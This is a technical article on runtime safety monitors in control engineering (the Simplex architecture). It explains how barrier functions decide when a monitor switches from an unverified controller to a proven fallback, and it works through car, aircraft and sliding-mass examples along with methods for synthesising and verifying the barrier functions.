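# Safety and security monitors that switch to a fallback controller when a barrier condition fails

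## How a safety monitor with a fallback controller works

A safety monitor with a fallback controller lets a physical system run under software that nobody has proved safe. This more capable software, often a neural network or a complex optimiser, controls the system most of the time. Engineers have proved that the fallback, a simpler controller, can keep the system within its safety rules. The monitor, a small piece of logic, chooses between the two at short intervals. It must switch to the fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. One way to detect such states in time is a barrier function, a formula that turns the system's state into a single number that falls towards zero as the system approaches the point where switching would be too late.

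Control engineers call the physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a water tank, the plant. The more capable software is the untrusted controller, also called the advanced, primary or high-performance controller. The simpler software is the fallback controller, also called the baseline, backup or recovery controller. Many papers call the monitor a decision module. The whole arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) surveys the wider family that includes Simplex and correcting filters, which are monitors that change the proposed input as little as safety requires instead of replacing the controller.

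"Untrusted" means only that no proof of safety exists, so the untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

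### One control period

The control period is the time between one monitor decision and the next. At the start of each period, sensors measure the plant's state, such as a car's position and speed. The untrusted controller uses that state to compute an input, such as a throttle setting. The fallback controller computes its own input, usually by a much simpler rule. The monitor uses the state and the untrusted controller's proposed input to compute where that input could take the plant.

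In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues, 2017), the monitor looks only one period ahead. It computes two sets of states: those the plant could be in at any time before the next decision, and those it could be in at the moment of that decision. It uses sets because disturbances make the exact outcome uncertain. No state in the first set may break a safety rule. Every state in the second must be recoverable, which means that the fallback could take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. If both tests pass, the proposed input goes to the actuators and the untrusted controller keeps control for another period. If either fails, the fallback takes over at once, while the plant is still in a state that it can handle.

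The monitor does not check whether the proposed input is good. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that there may be no way to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but the plant can safely carry it out if the simple controller can still manage the resulting state. The monitor then has another chance to switch one period later, and the guarantee extends by induction to all periods. After a switch, a separate test, the return condition, determines when the untrusted controller resumes control of the plant.

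### Why engineers verify the simple part

The capable controller is hard to prove safe enough to use without a monitor and fallback. Commercial aviation requires some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and even much weaker targets are hard to verify by testing alone. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, a lower fatality rate than human drivers. Any change to the code would invalidate those statistics.

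Formal proof takes a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has about 10,000 lines of code, and verifying it took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years, according to Jackson and colleagues. They doubt that anyone could verify the machine learning in autonomous vehicles, however much work went into it. They propose using a small trusted base, an old idea in computer security, in which the system is designed so that its safety depends on a few components and those components are verified.

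The safety proof covers the plant, the fallback and the switching test. It holds for any input from the untrusted controller, so developers can retrain, enlarge or replace that controller without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main attractions of the approach, along with the chance to try new control algorithms on real hardware. They also warn against using a monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the untrusted controller. The warning makes practical sense because a controller that keeps steering towards danger will keep triggering the fallback, and the plant will then perform no better than the fallback can make it.

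Sha illustrates the division of labour with sorting. Suppose programmers have verified Bubble Sort, which is simple and slow, but cannot verify a faster, more complicated program. They can still use the fast program. A small verified module lets it rearrange the items in the list but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. A timer limits how long the program can run. If the result is late or out of order, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The final output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, even if someone replaces it with a newer program or a person sorting by hand.

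The monitor has to examine where an input leads before the plant carries it out, because a car has already moved by the time a bad input shows its effect. A list, by contrast, does not change while a program checks it, and a wrong answer only means taking the time to sort again.

The trusted base also includes more than the monitor and the fallback controller. Sha requires that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt either of them, and that the fallback gets processor time when it needs it. The monitor also depends on an accurate estimate of the system's state. Jackson and colleagues point out that in a self-driving car, converting camera and laser data into "there is an obstacle 40 metres ahead" is harder and more error-prone than controlling the car. In a standard Simplex design, this conversion happens outside the monitor, which relies on the result. This hardly matters for a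 water tank with a level gauge, but it may be the weakest point of the safety argument for a car in traffic.

### The car and the wall

Hobbs and colleagues use a car approaching a wall to show that a system can be unsafe before it breaks any rule. The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall. A car two feet away and moving towards the wall at 100 miles per hour has not broken that rule, but it will hit the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second. To stop in two feet, it would have to slow down at roughly 167 times the acceleration of gravity, and good brakes on a dry road achieve about one.

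The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The safe set is the smaller set of those states from which the fallback is proven to keep the plant within the rules forever. A car that has not yet hit a wall but is moving too fast to stop in time is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. Speed matters as well as position, so a car two feet from the wall is in the safe set at walking pace, because it can still stop.

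The safe set also depends on the fallback controller. If the fallback brakes gently, the set excludes some states from which hard braking would have saved the car. A state is therefore safe in this sense only with respect to a particular plant and controller.

A set is forward invariant under a given controller if, whenever the plant's state x(t₀) is in the set, x(t) is in it at every later time t. The full constraint set almost never has this property, because brakes, engines and rudders have limited force. To keep the plant within its constraints forever, the designer has to find a smaller forward invariant set inside the constraint set.

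Nobody can simulate a plant for ever from every possible state, and a barrier function removes the need. It is a function h that assigns a number to each state and has two properties:

- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x, meaning every state that breaks a rule;
- the region where h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant under the fallback.

To establish the second property, a designer can look at the boundary alone. Wherever h(x) = 0, the fallback must move the plant in such a way that h does not decrease, or in symbols dh/dt ≥ 0. A trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 would have to pass through zero on its way to a negative value, and at zero the fallback stops the fall. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved the underlying theorem in 1942, and it holds under certain regularity conditions on h and on the plant's motion. For the car, h compares the distance left with the distance that full braking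 needs. It is positive while there is room to spare, zero when full braking would stop the car exactly at the wall, and negative once the car can no longer stop in time. (Many papers use the opposite sign, so that their function, usually written B, is positive on the unsafe states.)

The monitor must switch to the fallback before h turns negative. The barrier function guarantees that the plant stays in the region h ≥ 0 only while the fallback is in control. The untrusted controller can drive the plant out of that region, and once h is negative, the proof no longer applies to the fallback either. For the car, with the h just described, a negative value means that a crash is certain. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 article of the same title, Foo explains that the boundary of the safety rules cannot serve as the switching rule, just as nobody can prevent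 a collision by stopping a car right before it hits the wall. Using h = 0 as the boundary instead helps only if the monitor acts before the plant crosses it.

How early the monitor must switch depends on the control period. At 100 miles per hour, a car covers almost 15 feet in a tenth of a second. If the monitor decides ten times a second, it could leave the untrusted controller in charge when h is slightly above zero, and by the next decision the fallback controller might no longer be able to keep the car safe. So the monitor has to switch while h is still positive, with enough margin for the worst that the untrusted controller could do before the next decision.

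Most barrier functions are more cautious than the car's. They exclude some states from which the fallback would have succeeded, because the designer could not find a function that included them. In those states h is negative even though the plant is recoverable, so the monitor switches to the fallback sooner than it has to.

### From factory upgrades to barrier certificates

The Simplex architecture was first developed to solve a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot line. The line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change the code had stopped production.

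The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and let them vote, which does not protect against a design error that every copy shares. Voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the improvement has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version makes the system fail. The proposed architecture instead let new software control the plant while the plant's behaviour met a set of requirements, with a trusted safety controller in reserve. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller balances it, audience members could insert any bugs into the running control program without making the control worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line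 control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process for making semiconductors.

One could also hire separate teams to write different programs for the same task and have the programs vote. Foo reproduces a simple model from Sha's 2001 article that shows why this often disappoints. Let the probability that a program works be R = e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E the effort spent on it, in suitable units. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works with probability 0.90. If three teams split the same effort, each program works with probability only 0.74, and a majority of them works with probability 0.83, even on the generous assumption that their faults are independent. In this model, voting is more reliable than the single program only when E exceeds about 22. Sha concluded that reliability comes from having one component simple enough to get right, and that diversity as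 such is the wrong thing to spend effort on.

Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777. According to Sha, the airliner has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing author, supports only part of this account. The flight computers do have a reduced secondary mode, but they enter it when equipment failures rule out the normal mode, for example after a total loss of air data. Bartley does not mention a switch when the aircraft nears the edge of a safe region. The normal mode does discourage the pilot from banking too steeply by making the control wheel heavier, but the pilot can override this by pushing harder. Although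 the 777 is a good example of keeping a simple controller in reserve, it is therefore a poor example of a monitor that switches on a barrier condition.

The barrier function came from separate work on proving systems safe before anyone runs them. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) took a tool previously used to test whether nonlinear models fit data and applied it to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a pump turning on. Other methods of the time computed, exactly or approximately, every state the system could reach. Prajna and Jadbabaie instead checked inequalities on the function, which they called a barrier certificate, and on its rate of change.

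Yang and colleagues combined Simplex systems with barrier certificates in 2017. Designers of Simplex systems could already find the recoverable states, but the fast methods worked only for linear plants, and the general ones explored the state space, which takes computation that tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Errors in that exploration also accumulate as it extends further ahead, and a recoverable state is one from which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely. A barrier certificate for the plant under its fallback establishes this indefinite safety before the system runs. The monitor then only has to explore one control period ahead, which takes little computation and is fairly accurate. Yang and colleagues tried the combination on two small examples, a water tank and a car that obeys a stop sign.

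*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives the switching conditions automatically from the certificate, and reports that the plant stayed safe even while an attacker manipulated its neural controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) replaces the single fallback controller with several, each for a different control period, so that the system can save computing resources. One-period checks take very little computation at run time, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) observes, but their guarantees are only as accurate as the certificate behind them, and a restrictive certificate makes the monitor switch to the fallback unnecessarily.

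## Choosing the fallback controller and proving what it can keep safe

Designing a monitor starts with the fallback controller, because the safe set and the barrier function both depend on it. A usable fallback brings the plant into a condition that the plant can hold indefinitely without breaking a rule. A car can stand still, a helicopter can hover or land, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a clear area, and a spacecraft can coast on an orbit that stays away from other objects. Hobbs and colleagues call a set of such conditions a backup set. It is usually small, and it is usually easy to find because engineers know from experience which conditions are safe. The full safe set also includes every state from which the fallback brings the plant into the backup set without breaking a rule on the way.

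Keeping a system safe indefinitely is a demanding requirement. Hobbs and colleagues describe a chaser spacecraft near a target on a circular orbit. The chaser must keep a minimum distance from the target and must not run out of fuel. The fuel rule excludes any fallback that holds position by firing thrusters forever. Without thrust, the chaser can stay on the target's own orbit, far enough ahead or behind. If its velocity matches its position in the right way, it can also drift around the target on a closed ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The ellipse is safe when half its width is at least the minimum distance. But even the slightest disturbance pushes the chaser off either path, so a practical fallback has to steer it back. Steering uses fuel, so under constant disturbances the guarantee lasts only until the fuel runs out, as it does for a circling aircraft.

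In some places stopping is dangerous. A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway will not hit anything ahead, but another car may hit it from behind. The proof covers only the rules the designer wrote down, so the designer has to add the missing one, for example that the car must not stand in a traffic lane. The fallback must then end somewhere permitted, such as the hard shoulder. There is more to verify, because this fallback has to steer as well as brake and check that the shoulder is free.

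A single manoeuvre may also be unusable in some states. The F-16's ground-avoidance system must not start its pull-up during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Designers can instead provide several fallbacks, each with its own barrier function. The plant is recoverable whenever at least one of these functions is non-negative, as long as the monitor activates the matching fallback. The F-16 system has one manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. Engineers can verify such fixed manoeuvres in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues add that pilots trust a recovery more when it resembles what they learned in training.

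### The car's barrier function

Suppose the car is d metres from the wall and approaching it at v metres per second. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², about half of what good brakes achieve on a dry road, until the car stands still, and then holds it there. The untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Braking from speed v takes v/5 seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. The barrier function is the gap minus that distance:

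h(d, v) = d − v²/10

At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the car needs 40 metres to stop. With a gap of 50 metres at that speed, h = 10. For a car that is standing still or moving away from the wall, h = d.

This h is negative on every unsafe state, because those states have d < 0 and subtracting v²/10 from a negative number leaves it negative. Forward invariance remains to be checked. If the plant moves according to dx/dt = f(x) under the fallback, Nagumo's condition, which is both necessary and sufficient, reads

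∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

The symbol ∇h stands for the gradient, the list of slopes of h in each state variable, and by the chain rule the product equals dh/dt. While the car brakes, d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −5, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/5)(−5) = −v + v = 0.

The condition holds with no margin, because during braking the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking at h = 10 stops 10 metres from the wall, and one that starts at h = 0 stops just as it touches the wall. Under full throttle, dh/dt = −v − (v/5)(3) = −1.6v. At 20 m/s, h falls by 32 metres per second, so a reserve of 10 metres lasts less than a third of a second.

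When applying Nagumo's theorem, designers require that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary, because otherwise the inequality can hold while the plant leaves the region. Suppose a plant with one state moves at the constant rate dx/dt = 1, and h = −x³, so the region h ≥ 0 contains every x ≤ 0. At x = 0 the slope of h is zero, so dh/dt is zero and the inequality holds, yet the plant moves out of the region. The car example meets the gradient requirement because the slope of h with respect to d is always 1.

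The guarantee also assumes that the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the wall, hits it at about 9 m/s. The viability kernel is the largest set of states that any permitted controller could keep safe. If the car could brake at 10 m/s², the kernel would include a car at 20 m/s only 20 metres from the wall, half the distance this fallback needs.

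Formulas like this exist when someone can solve the fallback's motion by hand. Hobbs and colleagues do so for a vehicle that moves at constant speed and cannot stop. Suppose an aircraft flies at distance d from a long straight ridge, and its fallback is a left turn of radius R that it holds for ever. Let ψ be the aircraft's heading, measured anticlockwise from the direction pointing directly away from the ridge. The closest point of the circle to the ridge gives

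h = d − R(1 + sin ψ).

With a left turn as the fallback, an aircraft flying straight at the ridge needs a distance R. If it is flying parallel to the ridge, it needs 2R when the turn leads towards the ridge and no distance when the turn leads away. A right-turn fallback has the mirror-image function, h = d − R(1 − sin ψ). If both turns are available, the aircraft never needs more than R.

The gap d alone fails as a barrier function for the car, because at d = 0 it shrinks at the rate v however hard the car is braking. A common repair limits speed in proportion to the gap, which gives h = γd − v, with γ constant. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) uses this form, with γ = 4.5 per second, as a baseline in a study of how to keep an object off a wall after it has come closer than a preferred distance. For simplicity, the study puts no limit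 on the input. With the car's brakes, the same γ would let the car hit the wall, because it allows 20 m/s at 4.4 metres, and keeping to the speed limit from there takes braking of γv = 90 m/s², about nine times the acceleration of gravity. For braking of 5 m/s² to be enough at speeds up to 20 m/s, γ must not exceed 0.25 per second. The car then needs a gap of 80 metres at 20 m/s, twice as much as with the quadratic formula.

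*Braking within Barriers* (2025) and *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) both report that input limits make valid barrier functions especially hard to find, because the actuators may be unable to produce the input that would keep the plant safe. Both use methods that extend a small backup set by simulating the fallback controller from the current state.

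### Level sets of a Lyapunov function

Many fallbacks steer the plant towards a rest point. A Lyapunov function V is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the plant takes under the fallback, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. A plant that starts in the region V ≤ c therefore stays there. If that whole region lies inside the constraint set, h = c − V is a barrier function.

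For a linear plant with a linear fallback, V can be a quadratic function, and standard software finds it quickly even for plants with many states. However, V's level sets are then ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, and an ellipse inside a rectangular constraint set leaves out the corners.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example that also shows how easily a designer can overlook the input limit. A mass slides without friction, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, and both must stay between −1 and 1. An actuator accelerates the mass by u, also between −1 and 1. The fallback u = −x₁ − x₂ pulls the mass to the centre like a spring and slows it like a damper. The proposed Lyapunov function is

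V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under the fallback, the mixed terms cancel and dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. On the curve V = 1, the position never exceeds 0.92 and the velocity never exceeds 0.96, so the region V ≤ 1 fits inside the constraint set. Therefore, h = 1 − V seems to be a barrier function.

Hobbs and colleagues incorrectly state that the fallback's input stays within its limit of 1 throughout the constraint set. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the formula gives u = −2. Even on the curve V = 1, the size of u reaches √(2.1/1.31), or about 1.27, at a position of 0.60 and a velocity of 0.66. The actuator cannot deliver these inputs, so the real mass does not move as the proof assumes.

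One repair is to shrink the region. On the curve V = c, the largest input is 1.27 × √c, which stays within the limit for c up to 1.31/2.1, or about 0.62. The function h = 0.62 − V is therefore a valid barrier function, and the original proof applies to it unchanged. But the smaller region covers only 43% of the constraint set, compared with 69% for the region V ≤ 1.

The other repair is to redo the proof with the input that the actuator really delivers. Where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the actuator supplies −1, and

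dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂² + (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The last term is the amount that the missing force adds to dV/dt. Where the shortfall is greatest, dV/dt is −0.95 + 0.42 = −0.53. It stays at −0.18 or below along the whole stretch of V = 1 where the clipping acts, and by symmetry the same holds on the opposite side. Nagumo's condition is therefore satisfied, and h = 1 − V is a barrier function despite the clipping. The safe set still covers 69%, compared with the 92% it would cover with the best possible fallback.

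A fallback may also have to work quickly. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* starts from a recovery deadline: the plant must return from anywhere in its safe operating region to a smaller preferred region, where the untrusted controller takes over again. The method turns the deadline into a rate at which V must fall. If k control periods fit into the deadline, V has to shrink in each period by at least the fraction

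α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k),

where r is the distance from the rest point to the nearest edge of the preferred region, and R the distance to the farthest edge of the safe operating region. If R is five times r, the deadline is one second and the period is 20 milliseconds, then k = 50 and V must fall by about 6% per period. The formula treats distance as proportional to the square root of V, which is exact only when the level sets are spheres. With long, thin ellipsoids, the plant can need a faster rate to meet the deadline.

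An optimiser then searches for a fallback that achieves this rate and for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region the rules allow. For a four-state model of an aircraft's pitch, it found fallbacks with control periods of up to 120 milliseconds for a one-second deadline and up to 300 milliseconds for a 2.5-second deadline. For an inverted pendulum, a one-second deadline left safe sets too small to use, while a 2.5-second deadline allowed eight control periods.

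The optimisation takes about 0.43 seconds on an ordinary processor with 8 GB of memory. It is this fast because it handles only plants linearised around one operating point, so the guarantee weakens as the real plant moves away from that point. The constraints also do not limit the input, so before using such a fallback, a designer would have to check its largest input over the whole ellipsoid, as for the sliding mass.

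### Sum-of-squares optimisation

Sum-of-squares optimisation can find barrier functions with more flexible shapes. It uses the fact that a polynomial cannot be negative if it equals a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it cannot be negative for any x and y. The search for such a decomposition can be written as a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices that has efficient solvers.

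The designer chooses a degree for h and leaves its coefficients unknown. Nagumo's condition only has to hold where h = 0, so the designer adds a second unknown polynomial λ and requires dh/dt + λh to be a sum of squares. On the boundary λh vanishes, leaving dh/dt ≥ 0. The efficient solvers cannot handle the product λh because both polynomials are unknown. Practical tools therefore fix one polynomial, optimise the other, and then swap, which requires a valid h to start from. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) starts from a level set of a Lyapunov function and expands it step by step into other shapes, for a fallback that regulates voltage in a small power grid.

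Input limits can enter the optimisation as further constraints. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small backup set and its controller. It computes a larger set and a new controller that steers the plant from there into the original set within a fixed time, while respecting the safety rules and input limits. It also gives conditions under which the larger set can itself serve as a backup set, with a fallback made up of several control laws. This addresses the main weakness of a hand-picked backup set: the monitor can only be as permissive as the set and controller it starts from.

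The method generally requires the plant, the input and h to be polynomial. The car meets this requirement, but a pendulum does not, because its equations contain a sine. An exact change of variables can sometimes remove such terms, as Damare and colleagues did for their grid. The matrices also grow quickly with the number of states and the degree of the polynomial. At degree 4, the matrix has 6 rows for a plant with two states and 66 for one with ten. At degree 8, the counts are 15 and 1,001 rows. Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not show that no barrier function exists.

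A successful search needs checking too, because the solvers compute with rounded numbers. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) rechecked the output of a tool that trains polynomial Lyapunov functions and verifies them by sum-of-squares methods. The tool had reported success on seven of eight systems, but only three of those results held under strict conditions. A barrier function that is wrong by a rounding error may do no harm in practice, but safety then depends on the margin around it rather than on the proof.

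### Neural networks trained as barrier functions

A neural network can represent almost any shape of safe set, and the plant need not be polynomial. Damare and colleagues also implemented SyntheBC, a method that trains a network to serve as h. They sample states from different parts of the state space and train a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training only makes the network approximately right at the sampled states, so an exact solver, Gurobi, then searches for any state at which the network violates the definition of a barrier function. If it finds one, training continues with more samples from around that state. This repeats until the solver rules out a violation.

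The search can be exact because a ReLU network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and is linear within each one. But the network has kinks where regions meet, so it has no single slope there. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that some earlier checks, including one based on mixed-integer programming, assigned each unit a slope of zero or one at these kinks, which does not rigorously prove invariance.

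Their replacement is a version of Nagumo's condition for functions with kinks. Let wᵢ be the slope of h in region i. The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when wᵢ · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point x of every region that the boundary properly passes through. At a kink, the plant's motion must satisfy the inequality for every adjoining region. To find the regions, the algorithm takes one state with h > 0 and one with h < 0 and bisects the line between them until it locates the boundary. It then moves from region to region through their shared faces until it finds no new ones. This covers the whole boundary if it is in one piece.

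Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on plants with two to six states. Seven of the networks turned out not to be barrier functions at all. The best earlier method that avoids the assumption about slopes could confirm only five of the 24 and could not show that any were wrong. The new check is much faster, but its running time still climbs steeply:

| States of the plant | Units in the hidden layers | Running time (seconds) | Valid barrier function? |
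|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 96 and 96 | 774 | no |
| 3 | 96 and 96 | 19,686 | yes |
| 4 | 48 | 9,993 | yes |
| 6 | 20 | 19,842 | yes |
| 6 | 12 and 12 | 31,113 | no |

For six states, a network of 24 units took more than eight and a half hours. The designer does this work before the plant runs, so hours are acceptable, but each failed candidate requires more training and another check. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026), which builds input limits into the problem, also leaves plants with more states to future work.

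Verification can be faster if it gives up exactness. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small cells and computes linear bounds on the network, its slope and the plant's motion in each cell. If even the worst values within the bounds satisfy the conditions, so does the network. If they do not, the bounds may be too loose, so the algorithm splits the cell and tries again. The method handles larger networks than exact solvers can, and it works with smooth units as well as ReLU ones.

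Vertovec and colleagues show that at each state some input within the limits keeps the plant safe. Switching to a fallback controller requires a proof that the particular input the fallback chooses does so. A designer who starts from their result still has to construct a fallback that finds a safe input at every state, or use a correcting filter, which computes one at run time.

### Language models that propose barrier functions

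Experts often guess a good barrier function from the structure of the equations, and recent work uses language models for this step. *BarrierBench* (2025) is a collection of 100 systems for testing these models, and 68 of the systems need a controller as well as a barrier function. Finding both resembles the monitor designer's task, because the fallback and h have to work together.

Cao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to propose a formula for the certificate, which may be a barrier function or a Lyapunov function, and one for the controller where the system needs it. Software then lists the conditions that must hold for the certificate to be valid, including that the controller respects the input limits. After a quick test on sampled states, SMT solvers try to find a counterexample to each condition or prove that none exists. Conditions the solvers can't settle go to Lean,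 a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it cannot change the statement to be proved. If a condition fails, the model receives the counterexample or the error messages and proposes a new formula, up to five times per system.

One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. The plant has two states and two inputs, each limited to values between −1 and 1:

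dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₀

dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). These inputs never exceed one half in size, so the limits hold everywhere. On the boundary, where x₁² + x₂² = 1,

dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

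The two fractions sum to at least 1, because neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most one half, so the term that contains it subtracts at most 0.7. The cosine term is never negative. Therefore dh/dt is at least 0.3, and the plant cannot leave the disc. Two of the four solvers could not handle the cosine, a third needed state bounds that the problem did not supply, and the fourth timed out after 30 seconds. The Lean proof succeeded on the third attempt.

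Cao and colleagues tested the system on 105 problems, 80 from earlier papers and 25 that they extended or built themselves. The problems covered proofs of stability as well as safety. The system solved 81, while the model's first proposals alone solved 63. Together, five older tools could handle 51 of the problems. They reported solutions to 19, of which 11 passed strict checking. The new system solved 40 of the same 51. It also solved eight of the ten systems that had remained unsolved in *BarrierBench*.

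Lean mattered most for non-polynomial plants. Of the 81 successful certificates, SMT solvers alone could confirm all 41 for polynomial plants but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial plants. Plants with many states remain harder to certify. The full method solved eight of the 14 new high-dimensional systems, and it solved only one with either SMT or Lean alone.

These proofs apply only to plants without random disturbances. The method is also not designed to make the safe set large. In the worked example, the region proved safe is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, although the nearest unsafe state is 1.83 away.

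## Deciding when the monitor must switch

The switching condition must allow for how far h can fall before the monitor's next decision. The simplest condition compares the current value of h with a margin. Others predict h at the end of the coming control period or use its rate of change.

### Margin, prediction and rate of change

With a margin ε greater than zero, the monitor switches to the fallback when

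h(x) ≤ ε.

Hobbs and colleagues print this formula with the inequality reversed, as h(x) ≥ ε. A monitor built to the printed version would run the fallback in the middle of the safe set and switch to the untrusted controller near the boundary. This must be a misprint, because they write that the fallback acts near the boundary. Their next formula, for monitors that simulate the recovery at run time, is also reversed. It lists the conditions under which the untrusted controller may continue, but the fallback should take over when any of them fails.

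The margin has to be at least as large as the most that h can fall in one control period. For the car approaching a wall, h = d − v²/10, the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² and the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If the car accelerates at a constant rate a for t seconds and keeps moving towards the wall, it covers vt + at²/2 metres, and h falls by

(1 + a/5)(vt + at²/2).

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for the gap the car uses up, and a/5 for the change in its stopping distance. At 20 m/s and full throttle, the car covers 2.015 metres in a tenth of a second, so h falls by 1.6 × 2.015 = 3.224 metres. If any input is possible, the monitor must therefore switch at h ≤ 3.22 m, which at this speed means a gap of about 43.2 metres.

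A monitor that reads the proposed input can wait longer. If the untrusted controller proposes braking at 2 m/s², the car covers 1.99 metres and h falls by only 0.6 × 1.99 = 1.194 metres. The monitor then has to switch at h ≤ 1.19 m. The thresholds at 20 m/s depend on the input and on the control period as follows:

| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Threshold with a 0.1 s period (m) | Threshold with a 0.5 s period (m) |
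|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3.22 | 16.60 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| −2 | 1.19 | 5.85 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction helps most when the monitor decides infrequently. If the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, knowing that the car is about to brake at 2 m/s² lets the untrusted controller drive two metres further before the monitor must switch, which is a tenth of a second of driving. If it decides every half second, the gain is almost 11 metres.

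A fixed margin also makes the monitor switch unnecessarily at low speed. Suppose the untrusted controller brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s² to stop one metre from the wall. With ε fixed at 3.224 metres, the monitor interrupts this stop when the car has slowed to 3.85 m/s. The car is then 4.7 metres from the wall and would need only 1.5 metres to stop under full braking. At that speed h can fall by at most 0.64 metres in one period, so a margin recalculated for each speed would let the car finish its stop.

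The rate of change of h shows whether the plant is approaching the barrier or leaving it. In Wintz and Sanfelice's *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, the monitor switches to the fallback only if h is at or below one threshold and its rate of increase under the untrusted controller is at or below another. Both thresholds may vary with the state, so a designer can use larger margins where the plant moves faster. In their example, a plant with one position and one velocity must keep out of a disc in the position-velocity plane. The fallback takes over when h is at most 0.1 and is rising by no more than 0.1 per second. In a five-second simulation, the untrusted controller regained control after 2.4 seconds because it would move the plant away from the disc quickly enough, although the plant was still close to it.

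Wintz and Sanfelice also ran the example with model predictive control, which plans ahead by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. When its computations finished on time, the plant grazed the disc without entering. Small random delays made it enter, and switching controllers prevented this.

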